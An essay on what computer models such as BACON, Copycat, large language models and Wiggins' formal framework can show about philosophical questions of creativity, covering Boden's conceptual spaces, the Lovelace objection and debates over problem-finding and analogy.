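# What Computer Models of Creativity Can and Cannot Settle About the Philosophy of Creativity

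## What philosophers ask about creativity and what a program could show

The philosophy of creativity is the study of what makes a person, an activity or a finished thing creative, how creative work comes about, and which beings are capable of it. Plato, Kant and Nietzsche all wrote about poets and geniuses, but the topic never became central, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) notes that the phrase "philosophy of creativity" still sounds new to most philosophers. Computer scientists took an early interest. The British philosopher Margaret Boden recalled in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer school, often remembered as the birth of artificial intelligence, named creativity, invention and discovery among the new discipline's aims. Researchers in the field of computational creativity pursue those aims by building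 and studying programs whose behaviour people would call creative in a person. Some of them offer their programs as evidence on the philosophers' questions.

Boden (1936–2025), whose long reckoning with these questions The Marginalian (2025) thought few had matched, supplied much of the vocabulary that the field uses.

### What makes something creative

People apply the word "creative" to products (a clever design), processes (a novelist's way of working) and persons. Most definitions start with the product and define a creative process or person as one that produces creative products. According to what psychologists call the standard definition, something is creative if it is new and valuable. Novelty alone is not enough, since a random string of letters may be new but worthless. Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense".

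An idea can be creative even if someone else had it first. If Leibniz reached the calculus before Newton, and Newton did not know it, Newton's discovery was still creative because it was new to him. Boden calls this psychological novelty, or P-creativity, and reserves historical novelty, or H-creativity, for ideas that nobody has had before. Psychological novelty is the more basic notion, because whatever is historically new is also new to its maker. It is also the one a scientist can hope to explain. Boden (1994) points out in *Precis of The creative mind* that our record of who came first depends on floods, fashions, rivalries, illnesses and wars, which no theory of the mind will predict. The distinction matters to people who build programs, because a program that rediscovers something old can still meet the requirement of psychological novelty.

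Philosophers have been less willing than psychologists to accept the demand for value. Dustin Stokes objects that it explains nothing: a person who learns that a carburettor is useful has not learned how one works. A defender can answer that a definition need not explain anything, and that "creative" is a term of praise like "progress", which nobody uses for a change for the worse. Creative wrongdoing is harder to deal with. Swindlers keep ingenious accounts, and torturers have devised new methods. One could deny flatly that such things are creative, but that looks like a move made only to save the definition. Paisley Livingston asks merely that the thing be effective for its maker's purpose. Berys Gaut asks that it be good of its kind, so that a method can be good as torture without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird then imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims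 at once, before they have suffered enough to satisfy its inventor. It fails even as torture, and they would still call it creative, provided that its inventor came up with it in the right way. (A defender of value could perhaps reply that parts of the design must work well, or nobody would call it ingenious.)

"In the right way" is the phrase that matters for computers. Philosophers have proposed four process conditions, which are requirements on how a thing came about, beyond its being new and valuable.

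- **Surprise.** In Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell* a creative idea has to be surprising as well as new and valuable. One of her examples is a cartoon of Ken Livingstone, London's first elected mayor, with the crest and tail of a newt.
- **Originality.** Maria Kronfeldner requires that the maker did not copy. Had Newton taken the calculus from Leibniz, he would have deserved no credit for creating it.
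- **Spontaneity.** Kronfeldner and Gaut both hold that a creator cannot work from an exact plan which gives away the result. A pupil who finds the roots of an equation with the textbook formula knows beforehand that the formula will deliver them.
- **Agency.** A creative thing must come from an agent, on most versions one acting intentionally. A snowflake can be intricate, beautiful and unlike any other, but nobody made it.

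According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only a handful of philosophers explicitly endorse the agency condition, though more than endorse any other condition. The psychologists it surveys do not mention agency. Most philosophers in the debate agree that creativity requires some special kind of process, but they disagree about which kind.

If even one of these conditions is correct, nobody can tell that a thing is creative just by looking at it. Suppose a walker finds a captivating arrangement of stones on a beach and calls it creative, then learns that wind and waves put the stones there. The walker can still admire the pattern but, under the agency condition, can no longer call it creative. Judging whether a computer's handsome pictures are creative likewise requires evidence about how the computer made them.

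In her account of the creative process, Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as physicists did when they compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity is a search within a conceptual space, her term for the elements and rules that determine which ideas are possible within a style or field. Dickens was exploring English grammar when he described Scrooge with a long string of adjectives. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music have a home key. Boden defined conceptual spaces fairly informally, and others have since tried to define them mathematically.

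Some philosophers doubt that any account of this sort could succeed. Stokes and Paul, in *Naturalistic Approaches to Creativity*, describe Carl Hausman's view that nobody could, even in principle, predict or explain a truly creative product from earlier events. Kronfeldner answers that a world in which everything has a cause can still contain new things. On her view, creativity rules out certain causes, such as copying and routine, and leaves plenty of others for science to find. Hausman's standard seems too high, since we ordinarily call a good song creative without supposing that it is impossible to explain.

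### The Lovelace objection and Boden's four questions

In remarks published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a computing machine designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Later writers have drawn from this the Lovelace objection, the claim that a computer originates nothing because it does only what its programmers have told it to do. Lovelace did not write "only"; Boden adds it in square brackets when she quotes the passage. By the same reasoning, a machine that follows rules seems unable to surprise anyone or depart from a plan, and any credit for its output would seem to belong to the engineers.

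Boden accepts that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but it does not follow that the programmer told it what to produce. Boden remarks that if programmers had that much control, there would be no bugs. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a draughts program that learned to beat him. These examples are a good answer to anyone who thinks programmers must know what their programs will produce. They are a weaker answer to the complaint that the programmer deserves the credit, since a person can be responsible for results he did not foresee.

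She also thought that people who press the objection run together four separate questions, which she named the Lovelace questions:

1. Can computational ideas help us to understand human creativity?
2. Could a computer appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer appear to recognise creativity?
4. Could a computer, however impressive its performance, really be creative?

Boden treats the first three questions as scientific. People can find out whether a model improves our explanations of human thought, whether a program's work looks creative, and whether the program can tell good ideas from bad ones. She answers yes to all three. She thinks the question of whether a computer could *really* be creative is philosophical, because it is worded so that the machine can already perform as well as anyone likes, and no further performance could decide it. The remaining disputes are about the nature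 of meaning, whether a science of consciousness is possible, and whether people could ever accept a computer as part of their moral community. She warned in 2009 that even her youngest readers should not expect definite answers in their lifetimes.

In the précis, Boden considers four arguments against the claim that a computer could really be creative. Two come from the philosopher John Searle. The first is that brain tissue can support a mind and silicon cannot. Boden replies that this may be true, but it is an empirical claim that we have no particular reason to believe. The second is that a program only shuffles symbols that mean nothing to the machine. She replies that a running program has causal powers, and that some of what it does is the sort of thing that makes understanding possible in people and animals, though she does not claim that it understands in the full sense. The third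 argument is that creators must judge their ideas consciously, which no computer can do. Boden answers that it is not obvious that judging has to be conscious. The fourth is moral. Calling a machine creative without scare quotes would commit us to respecting its goals and opinions, and whether to do so is a choice for society that no discovery could settle.

Boden thought that none of the arguments was conclusive, but she did not believe that computers can really be creative. In *State of the art*, Boden (2000) told readers who shared this view, "For the record, I agree with you," adding that her reasons were perhaps largely different from theirs. She thought the question had nothing to do with the psychology of creativity.

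Her distinction between scientific and philosophical questions is useful, but the two overlap. Value is part of her definition of creativity, and she says that identifying a creative idea takes social judgements as well as science. An experimenter who tests whether a program appears creative therefore has to adopt somebody's standards of value. Empirical facts can also bear on the philosophical question. If creativity requires that the maker did not copy, we can inspect a program to find out whether it meets that requirement.

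A related distinction, modelled on Searle's weak and strong AI, separates weak from strong artificial creativity. A system has weak artificial creativity if it behaves as if it were creative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes to mean that it produces things that are valuable and new to it. Several programs arguably did that well before the current image generators. A system has strong artificial creativity if it actually is creative. If the standard definition of creativity is complete, a machine that makes new and valuable things is creative, and there is no difference between weak and strong creativity. Anyone who adds a process condition has to say which process is required before anyone can check whether a machine has it.

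### Four uses of a program in a philosophical argument

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who turned to artificial intelligence at the end of the 1960s, gave an early defence of using programs in philosophy. In *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) argued that computing resembles the invention of writing more than the invention of paper, because it matters as a new means of expressing thoughts and the machine is only the medium. In notes to a later edition, he argued that science and philosophy overlap because both investigate what sorts of things are possible and how they are possible, and that people who design artificial minds do the same.

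The simplest use of a program is to refute the claim that no machine could do a certain thing, by doing it. Boden gives the example of some theorists of biology and computing who held that no program could develop a fundamentally new capacity, such as the first sensitivity to light, because the programmer decides in advance what kinds of data the system can take in. At the University of Sussex, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell were using a genetic algorithm, a procedure that makes random changes and keeps the best results, to evolve oscillator circuits in real hardware. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that nobody had designed, and it picked up the signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order in which someone had set the switches and a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. Boden concludes that such changes can happen in a machine,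 though she doubts that anyone could confidently set out to produce one.

A proof by example works only if both sides agree that the example counts, which is easy for radio reception but hard for creativity. Hausman holds that a product that can be explained is never truly creative, so his followers would reject any program whose workings we can trace. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and hardware, have faced the same problem. Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, report doubts about whether such systems can settle questions about life before people agree on how to define it. A failed program also does not prove that something is impossible, since the next one may succeed.

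Writing a program can also make a vague idea exact. A leading expert on Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie Houses, about forty buildings in a clearly recognizable style, called their architectural balance "occult". Boden (1994), in *Creativity*, contrasts this with a grammar of three-dimensional shapes that Koning and Eizenberg published in 1981. Its rules, followed on paper or by computer, produce both the houses Wright designed and new ones that experts place in the same style. The grammar also ranks features by how fundamental they are. The designer must settle the fireplace early because much else depends on it, while balconies come late and affect little else.

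Exact rules may still be wrong, and here someone with a trained eye must still judge whether they are right. Some ideas are also hard to state as exact rules. Boden notes that in programs that evolve pictures, a human usually picks the winners, because artists cannot state their aesthetic values clearly enough for a machine to apply them. A programmer who defines "surprising" as, say, "improbable" has made a choice, and a philosopher who meant something else by the word is free to reject it.

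The builders of a model meant to explain human creativity can compare it with what people have done. For a program that designs villas in the manner of the Renaissance architect Palladio, Boden lists three tests. It should produce villas that Palladio did design, produce others that he might have designed, and avoid those that he would not have. Only the first can be checked against the historical record alone, since the other two call for taste as well as historical evidence. Similar villas are also weak evidence of how Palladio thought, because two systems can produce the same design in different ways. Many AI researchers do not mind if their programs work in ways that people do not. Modellers who want a closer match to human thinking can build in human limits. One jazz program that Boden discusses improvises with very simple rules, because its author restricted its short-term memory to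 match a person's. That restriction makes it more plausible that musicians use such rules. Whether they actually do is, as Boden says of such models generally, an additional question and not always an easy one.

The remaining use of a program is as a thought experiment, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended. According to Dennett's *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, most AI projects are closer to thought experiments than to laboratory experiments, because their makers are exploring ways in which things might be done. But the model has to run, so its maker can't rely on some of the assumptions that a philosopher would accept without checking. Programs also fail often, which can surprise their makers in a way that a philosopher's thought experiment rarely does. When a critic says that an approach cannot work, it may be hard to tell whether the critic has proved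 it impossible or just failed to imagine how it could work. Dennett gives the AI researcher's answer as "Build it and see". Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, likewise counts "computational thought experiments" as an innovation in philosophical method.

Dennett acknowledged that running a model replaces some of the builder's assumptions, but "not all" of them. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995), which he addressed to robot builders, he added that when the data come out wrong, they can tinker with the robot until it conforms to the point they set out to show. He borrowed Ronald de Sousa's description of much philosophy as "intellectual tennis without a net" and told the roboticists that they did have nets, but of variable height. He approved of the practice as a shrewd way to find out what can be made to work. However, a successful demonstration is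 hard to weigh without knowing how many versions came before it and what the builders simplified to get the last one running.

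## BACON and Copycat: is discovery a search by rules?

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, thought scientific discovery needed no theory of its own. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he claims that scientists make discoveries by the same processes that people use to choose a chess move, diagnose an illness or design a house. They search through possibilities. Since there are usually too many to try them all, they rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out promising steps but sometimes fail. Simon thought "insight" was another word for recognising something familiar, and that we could either define "genius" in similarly ordinary terms or do without the word.

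Much of Simon's evidence came from programs. He and his colleagues took a discovery from the history of science, gave a program what they considered the discoverer's starting point, and let it search. If the program found the same law, its heuristics were sufficient for finding it, and so offered what he called "a possible explanation" of the scientist's success. This proof by example works only if the program and the scientist had the same starting point. Most objections to these programs have been about what the programmers put into them.

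### How BACON found Kepler's third law

The best known of the programs is BACON, named after Francis Bacon, the English philosopher who wanted science to proceed from observations to laws. Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Simon developed it in several versions from 1978 onwards and described it in their book *Scientific Discovery* (1987). Its input is a table of measurements. The program looks for a column in which the value stays constant. If it finds none, it makes a new column using two rules:

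- If two quantities rise together, try their ratio.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, try their product.

It then treats the new column like a measured one and starts again.

In 1619, the astronomer Johannes Kepler published his third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, the time it takes to complete an orbit. The table below gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years.

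| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.202 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

From Mercury to Jupiter, D and P rise together, so the first rule is to take their ratio, D/P. That ratio is not constant but falls as D rises, so the second rule is to multiply D by D/P, which gives D²/P. This is not constant either. It rises as D/P falls, so the second rule applies again. Multiplying D/P by D²/P gives D³/P², which is the same for all three planets to within about a third of one per cent. BACON allows for small errors in the data, so it stops here and reports a law. In Kepler's own version, the period varies as the 3/2 power of the distance.

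Nothing in the two rules is specific to astronomy. In *Computerized Creativity*, a review of this work, the philosopher Thagard lists laws associated with Boyle, Ohm, Coulomb, Snell, Black and Joule among those that BACON and its sister programs found. Boden cites the rediscovered laws as examples of psychological novelty. They also bear on the spontaneity condition, which rules out plans that reveal the result in advance. BACON runs an algorithm, but nobody could derive D³/P² from its two rules without working through the data, and the programmers knew the answer only because Kepler had found it.

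Simon also wanted to know whether people would search in the same way. For *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Simon gave 14 students the planetary distances and periods without telling them what the numbers were, asked for a law that would summarise them, and recorded the students as they worked. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using heuristics much like BACON's. This is better evidence about human thinking than the program alone could provide, because the recordings show how the students reached their answers. But it covers only people who already have the right two columns of figures, and most of them still did not find the law.

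### What Kepler had to work with

The historian of science Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, checked BACON's discoveries against the historical record. The first version of the program did not use real planets at all. Its data were three invented ones, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, which the programmers acknowledged having contrived to fit the law exactly. Heeffer points out that other formulas fit these numbers just as well, for example

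P = (11D² + 85D − 36) / 60.

BACON never generated this formula, because its rules build only ratios and products. Heeffer infers that the programmers set up the rules to find Kepler's law. That seems too strong, since the same rules led to many other laws. The formula also fails for real planets, giving Mercury a period slightly below zero. Still, the formula shows that the data alone did not determine the answer. BACON arrived at Kepler's law rather than a rival partly because its programmers had decided what sort of formula it should search for.

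A later version used realistic distances, close to those of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. It replaced the period with a "slope", which appears to be the number of degrees a planet moves around the Sun in a day. Heeffer objects that Kepler's book contains no such table. The objection is minor, because dividing 360 by the slope gives the period in days, and Kepler knew the periods.

Heeffer has a stronger case with the law of refraction. When light passes from air into water, the sines of its angles before and after bending are in a fixed ratio. BACON's programmers supplied the sines. For many centuries, the standard measurements were Ptolemy's from the second century, which do not follow this law. His angles for light entering water go up by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, with each increase half a degree smaller than the last, probably because he or someone after him adjusted them to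 fit an arithmetical pattern favoured by astronomers of the time. A program that fitted a curve to Ptolemy's table would have found a simple quadratic formula that matches the table exactly but does not correctly describe how light bends.

In 1604 Kepler complained that Witelo, a medieval author who had used nearly the same figures, must have tidied them up. Kepler himself drew a diagram of the light rays and checked whether the ratio between some pair of lines in it stayed fixed as the angle changed. Heeffer counts eleven such hypotheses, all of which Kepler rejected, either by geometry or by comparing them with measurements. He missed the ratio he needed, which was also in the diagram.

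With the third law, too, Kepler seems to have begun with an idea and then gone to the data. He believed that God had arranged the planets according to geometry and musical harmony, and he spent years fitting such proportions to Brahe's observations. By his own account, he thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it because of a calculation error, and came back to it on 15 May. Heeffer concludes that working upwards from data "not at all fits" what Kepler did. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, since Heeffer also says that nobody knows exactly how the idea came to Kepler.

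These criticisms weaken BACON as an account of Kepler but do little harm to Simon's general thesis, since proposing ratios and testing them one after another is also a search guided by heuristics. Heeffer agrees that discovery is a form of problem-solving and has built a program that generates Kepler's hypotheses about refraction. BACON's designers guessed that finding formulas in data took up only 1 to 10 per cent of a scientist's time.

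### Finding the problem

A different objection is that the rest of the scientist's time includes the creative part. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi came to this view by watching artists. The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* describes an experiment in which some artists treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time working out what the problem should be. Csikszentmihalyi and his teacher Jacob Getzels called the latter problem-finding. Getzels placed problems on a scale. At one end, a teacher asks for the area of a rectangle, and everyone except the pupil knows the question, the method and the answer. At the other end, nobody knows any of the three or has noticed that there is a problem.

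Csikszentmihalyi used this distinction against Simon in the journal *New Ideas in Psychology* in 1988. Simon kept saying that if you give BACON the data Kepler had, it will find Kepler's law. Csikszentmihalyi argued that the creative part was choosing those data from everything Kepler might have looked at, and that the programmers had already done this. A fair test of a program meant to repeat Darwin's discovery would supply everything Darwin could have known, relevant or not, with no hint about what to look for. The objection returned in 2026, when AI systems were proving theorems that people had posed. Csikszentmihalyi also complained that BACON had no curiosity, emotion or motive for working on planets or anything else.

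Simon replied in the same issue, and Csikszentmihalyi answered him. The answer, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi 2014), quotes parts of Simon's reply. Simon accused him of "glorifying unreason" and asked why he supposed that anyone doubted the importance of motivation. He also denied that finding a problem was a different kind of activity from solving one. His example was the biochemist Hans Krebs, who had a new academic post and needed a research programme, so designing one was the problem he had to solve. Csikszentmihalyi replied that every academic hoping for tenure is in that position, but few come up with a creative problem. He also asked why Alexander Fleming had bothered to inspect his left-over Petri dishes when thousands of equally well-trained researchers did not.

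Simon had already set out a fuller account of where problems come from, using his own career. As a student in 1935, he studied how the city of Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying people to lead activities. His economics course had taught him to expect that officials would compare what one more dollar would achieve in each use. They did not, and he could not see how they would have done it. This surprise led him to ask how people make decisions when they cannot calculate the best one, a question he was still working on 52 years later. On this account, people find a new problem when they notice something wrong while working on another. KEKADA, his and Deepak Kulkarni's program modeling Krebs's research on how the body makes urea, works roughly this way. It forms expectations about experiments and searches for an explanation when a result does not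 match.

This is a reasonable answer to the claim that problem-finding cannot be a search. It remained open whether problem-finding is a search in the important cases, because Simon had no program that could have made his own discovery. He admitted that he was "waving my hands", and that nobody had investigated what KEKADA would need to make it. Csikszentmihalyi's position was also more moderate than it first appeared. He denied ever having meant that creativity was nothing but problem-finding, and he expected that programs descended from Simon's might one day replicate it. Those programs would have to invent their own heuristics, decide which problems were interesting, and be able to refuse problems they were given.

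His two remaining complaints about BACON were that the programmers chose the data because they knew it contained a regularity, and that they gave the program its ability to describe regularities. The first complaint is serious, but the second would also count against most human scientists, because they learned algebra from other people.

The point about motivation is harder to assess because it could mean either that motivation helps explain why people make discoveries or that a machine without motives cannot produce anything creative. The first claim is clearly true. Csikszentmihalyi observed that even a Newton thinks slowly compared with a computer and cannot give his whole mind to one question, so what keeps him working on it matters a good deal. A theory of human creativity that leaves this out is incomplete. The second claim does not follow from the first, since a machine that never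 gets bored may not need a reason to carry on. To reach it, one would have to add and defend something like the agency condition.

Csikszentmihalyi also compared BACON to a forger who makes a perfect copy of a Rembrandt. Only Rembrandt changed the art of painting, and Csikszentmihalyi holds that nothing is creative until experts in the field accept that it has made such a change. The comparison is not quite fair, because a forger works from the original, whereas BACON had no access to Kepler's law and had to derive it. BACON therefore meets the requirement not to copy, even if its programmers made the derivation easy. Its result was not historically new, but most philosophers do not require historical novelty for creativity.

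The next dispute centred on a different gap in Simon's account. In the 1950s he had explained why a few words in any book are very common while about half occur only once. He remembered finding the formula for this pattern much as BACON would have. To explain the formula, he pictured a cascade of pools in which water flows into each pool from the one above as fast as it flows out to the one below. When a word that has occurred once occurs again, it moves into the pool of words that have occurred twice, and so on. This analogy gave Simon a new way of describing the problem, but he conceded that he had "not accounted at all" for where it came from.

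### Copycat and the choice of a description

In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter argue that the hardest part of thinking is getting from a mass of raw information to a description that suits the purpose at hand, and that much of AI had skipped this step. BACON was one of their examples. They argued that Kepler would hardly have needed years if someone had given him a list of only each planet's distance and period and told him to find an equation. They also used Qin and Simon's experiment against BACON, arguing that if students can find the law in a single session with the data BACON had, then both the students and BACON were doing something much easier than what Kepler did.

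The experiment supports Simon's claim that ordinary search is enough to get from the two columns to the law. But it also suggests that this step was a small part of Kepler's achievement, and it leaves open whether the larger part was a search too.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter made the same complaint about the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program by Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner. It finds analogies, such as the one between the solar system and the atom, by matching two descriptions written in logical notation. If a person writes both descriptions and includes in each the relations that will match, that person has already done most of the work of finding the analogy.

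Their alternative was Copycat, which Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built to solve puzzles with strings of letters. In a typical puzzle, abc becomes abd, and the program has to say what xyz becomes. Copycat starts with little more than the letters and their positions, and has to build its own description of them. It has four main parts.

- The **workspace** holds the strings and whatever the program has noticed about them so far.
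- The **slipnet** is a network of concepts such as "successor", "predecessor", "leftmost", "rightmost", "first" and "last". Concepts become active when the program finds instances of them, and under the right conditions one concept can "slip" into a related one.
- **Codelets** are small pieces of code that each do one minor job, such as noticing that b follows a, or linking a letter in one string to a letter in another. The program picks them at random, favouring the more urgent ones.
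- The **temperature** is a number that measures how badly the current descriptions hang together. When it is high the program chooses more randomly, and when it falls the program sticks with what it has.

Given abc and abd, Copycat usually describes the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor". In xyz the rightmost letter is z, which has no successor because the designers did not let the alphabet wrap round to a. The program is stuck, so the temperature goes up and the program begins to take its descriptions apart. In many runs it then uses a duller rule, "replace the rightmost letter by d", and answers xyd. In some runs a codelet detects that a is the first letter of the alphabet and z the last. If a corresponds to z, then xyz is the mirror image of abc, and the other concepts slip to match: "rightmost" becomes "leftmost" and "successor" becomes "predecessor". The rule is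 now "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", which gives wyz.

Boden calls this answer "surprisingly elegant". She also notes that the program can rate one answer as better than another, using the final temperature. Her other example is mrrjjj. Copycat's answers include mrrkkk, which moves the last group of letters on by one, and mrrjjjj. The second answer makes sense if one counts the letters in each group and ignores which letters they are. The groups have one, two and three letters, and 1-2-3 becomes 1-2-4 just as abc becomes abd. To reach this answer, the program has to change which features of the string it treats as important, and BACON never does anything like that with its columns.

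Forbus, Gentner, Arthur Markman and Ronald Ferguson defended the Structure-Mapping Engine in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (1998). They agreed that building descriptions is important, but denied that it has to be mixed up with comparing them. One program can build descriptions and another can compare them, and the two can take turns, so that a partial match leads to a better description and then to a better match. They also argued that Copycat relied heavily on its designers, who had chosen every concept in the slipnet and written every codelet for letter strings. Nobody could use the program on atoms or stories without rebuilding most of it, whereas the Structure-Mapping Engine applied one procedure to many subjects.

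This reply is fair up to a point. Copycat chooses among descriptions of a problem, but it can build them only from the concepts its designers gave it. Even the dead end at z, which leads to its best answer, exists because the designers ruled out a circular alphabet. Copycat shows that a program need not be given a finished description of its problem, but not that a program can invent the concepts a new description requires, which may have been the difficult part for Kepler.

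### Letter strings and planets in neural networks

Large language models changed this dispute because nobody writes their concepts by hand. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 and university students several kinds of analogy problem, including letter strings like Copycat's. GPT-3 did as well as the students or better on most of them, although its makers had trained it to predict text and had not designed it for analogies.

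The model's training text was enormous, however, and the alphabet appears throughout it in the usual order. So Martha Lewis and Mitchell, the co-designer of Copycat, gave people and GPT models the same kinds of puzzle with altered alphabets. They either shuffled the letters and stated the new order, or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models they tested did noticeably worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models' skill was less general than it had seemed.

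Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To find the next letter in an unfamiliar order, one has to keep track of positions in a list, and language models of that period were known to be poor at counting. When the researchers let GPT-4 count by writing and running short programs, it performed about as well as people.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of making an analogy. If applying "successor" to a new alphabet is part of understanding the concept, the models' failures show that they understood it less well than people do. If it is a clerical task, letting a model use code for it is no more unfair than letting a student use paper. The models are several generations old, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But the exchange weakened the 1992 objection in one respect, because a system had produced workable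 descriptions of letter strings without being given a list of concepts to build them from.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the physics behind them, just as astronomy moved from Kepler's patterns to Newton's laws. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict where each planet would be next. It predicted almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

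Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on examples of the gravitational force acting on a planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had organised its knowledge of orbits around masses, positions and velocities should have needed only a few examples to predict the forces well, but this network predicted them poorly. The researchers next ran a program that searches for a formula connecting the predicted forces with the masses and the distance, which is essentially what BACON did, but with modern methods. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's, and three did not include distance. The same search found Newton's law for every sample when they used a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

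The test may have been unfair, because a small planet's path reveals hardly anything about its mass, and the force depends on the mass. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by training another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but the resulting formula was also wrong. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones, but when the researchers trained a network further to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so it had learned only as much about the board as it needed for predicting legal moves.

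The orbit study supports Chalmers, French and Hofstadter on the point that mattered most to them. Finding the formula was easy for a program that had the right quantities, but learning to predict orbits very well did not give a network those quantities. The result applies to networks trained in one particular way, and another network might do better. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network by Lemos and colleagues that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

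*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the plain transformer failed and, as its subtitle indicates, looks for the answer in inductive biases. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit several. BACON was biased toward ratios and products, which is why three invented planets were enough for it to settle on Kepler's law. A learner with no preferences would have had no reason to choose that law over Heeffer's quadratic.

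## Boden's conceptual spaces made exact: is changing the rules a separate kind of creativity?

Boden classed BACON as a model of exploratory creativity because it could search only the conceptual space its programmers had laid out. She thought Galileo and the scientists BACON imitated had done something greater by asking whether mathematics could describe nature at all. In her terms, their creativity was transformational. Whether transformation differs in kind from exploration has been disputed since the early 1990s.

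### Ideas that could not have come before

Boden compares the rules of a conceptual space to English grammar. Probably nobody before her had written a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain three miles from some artificial flowers. But any competent speaker could have produced it with the grammar they already had, so she counts it as merely new. A radically creative idea is one the existing rules could not have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she was fond of calling such ideas "downright impossible" within the earlier space.

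Her standard examples come from music, geometry and chemistry. A piece of tonal music starts in a home key and must finish there. Early composers left the home key rarely, and only for closely related keys. Later composers changed key more often and more daringly. By the late nineteenth century, a single bar might contain many changes, and the home key was clear only at the beginning and end of a piece. Schoenberg then dropped the home key and proposed new constraints, such as using every note of the chromatic scale.

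Mathematicians dropped Euclid's fifth axiom, which in its usual modern form says that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on the line. This gave them geometries in which the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

The chemist August Kekulé had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, but a string did not fit the bonds that the atoms in benzene can form. Dozing by the fire, he pictured a snake seizing its own tail, and he guessed that benzene was a ring. Boden thinks we can explain this step if Kekulé already associated snakes with molecules, knew the difference between open and closed curves, and had the habit of trying the opposite of an assumption.

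When Boden says that an idea was impossible, she means that a particular set of rules could not generate it, just as squaring a whole number cannot give 50. This raises the question of how anyone reaches an idea that their own rules exclude. Boden answers that there are general methods for changing rules, such as dropping a constraint or negating it. Her critics reply that a method for changing rules is just another set of rules.

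### A universe of 2,401 tunes

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins tried to state Boden's scheme exactly in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006). He thought she had not clearly separated the rules that decide what belongs in a space from the rules people use to find things in it. His framework has four main parts.

- **U**, the universe, contains every possible concept, including unfinished ones.
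- **R** is the set of rules that mark out the conceptual space, by picking which members of U belong to it.
- **T** is the search method that a particular creator uses to get from one concept to another.
- **E** is the set of rules for judging how good a concept is.

A small example shows how they fit together. Let U be all the four-note tunes made from the seven notes from C up to B, which gives 7 × 7 × 7 × 7 = 2,401 tunes. Let R require a tune to start and end on C. Only the two middle notes are free, so 7 × 7 = 49 tunes qualify. If tunes no longer have to end on C, three notes are free and the space grows to 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 tunes, of which 294 are new. One of these is C–D–E–F, which the old rules excluded, so the change is a small version of what Schoenberg did.

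But C–D–E–F was one of the 2,401 tunes from the start. Dropping the rule changed only which members of U belong to the style. Wiggins argues that transformation makes sense only if there is a universe larger than the conceptual space. If the space already held everything, exploration could reach any idea and nobody would need to change the rules. This is consistent with Boden's view, since she meant only that the old rules excluded the idea, but it undercuts any suggestion that transformation creates ideas from nothing.

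The framework also allows for a change Boden had not described, in which the method changes but the rules stay the same. A composer might always start on C and then either repeat the last note or move to the one next to it. This method, the composer's T, finds only four of the 49 permitted tunes: C–C–C–C, C–C–D–C, C–D–C–C and C–D–D–C. C–E–G–C obeys both rules, but the composer cannot reach it without a new method. Wiggins compares an expert organist, who can harmonise a melody in Bach's style at sight, with a beginner who struggles to do it. Both follow the same R, but the organist has a better T.

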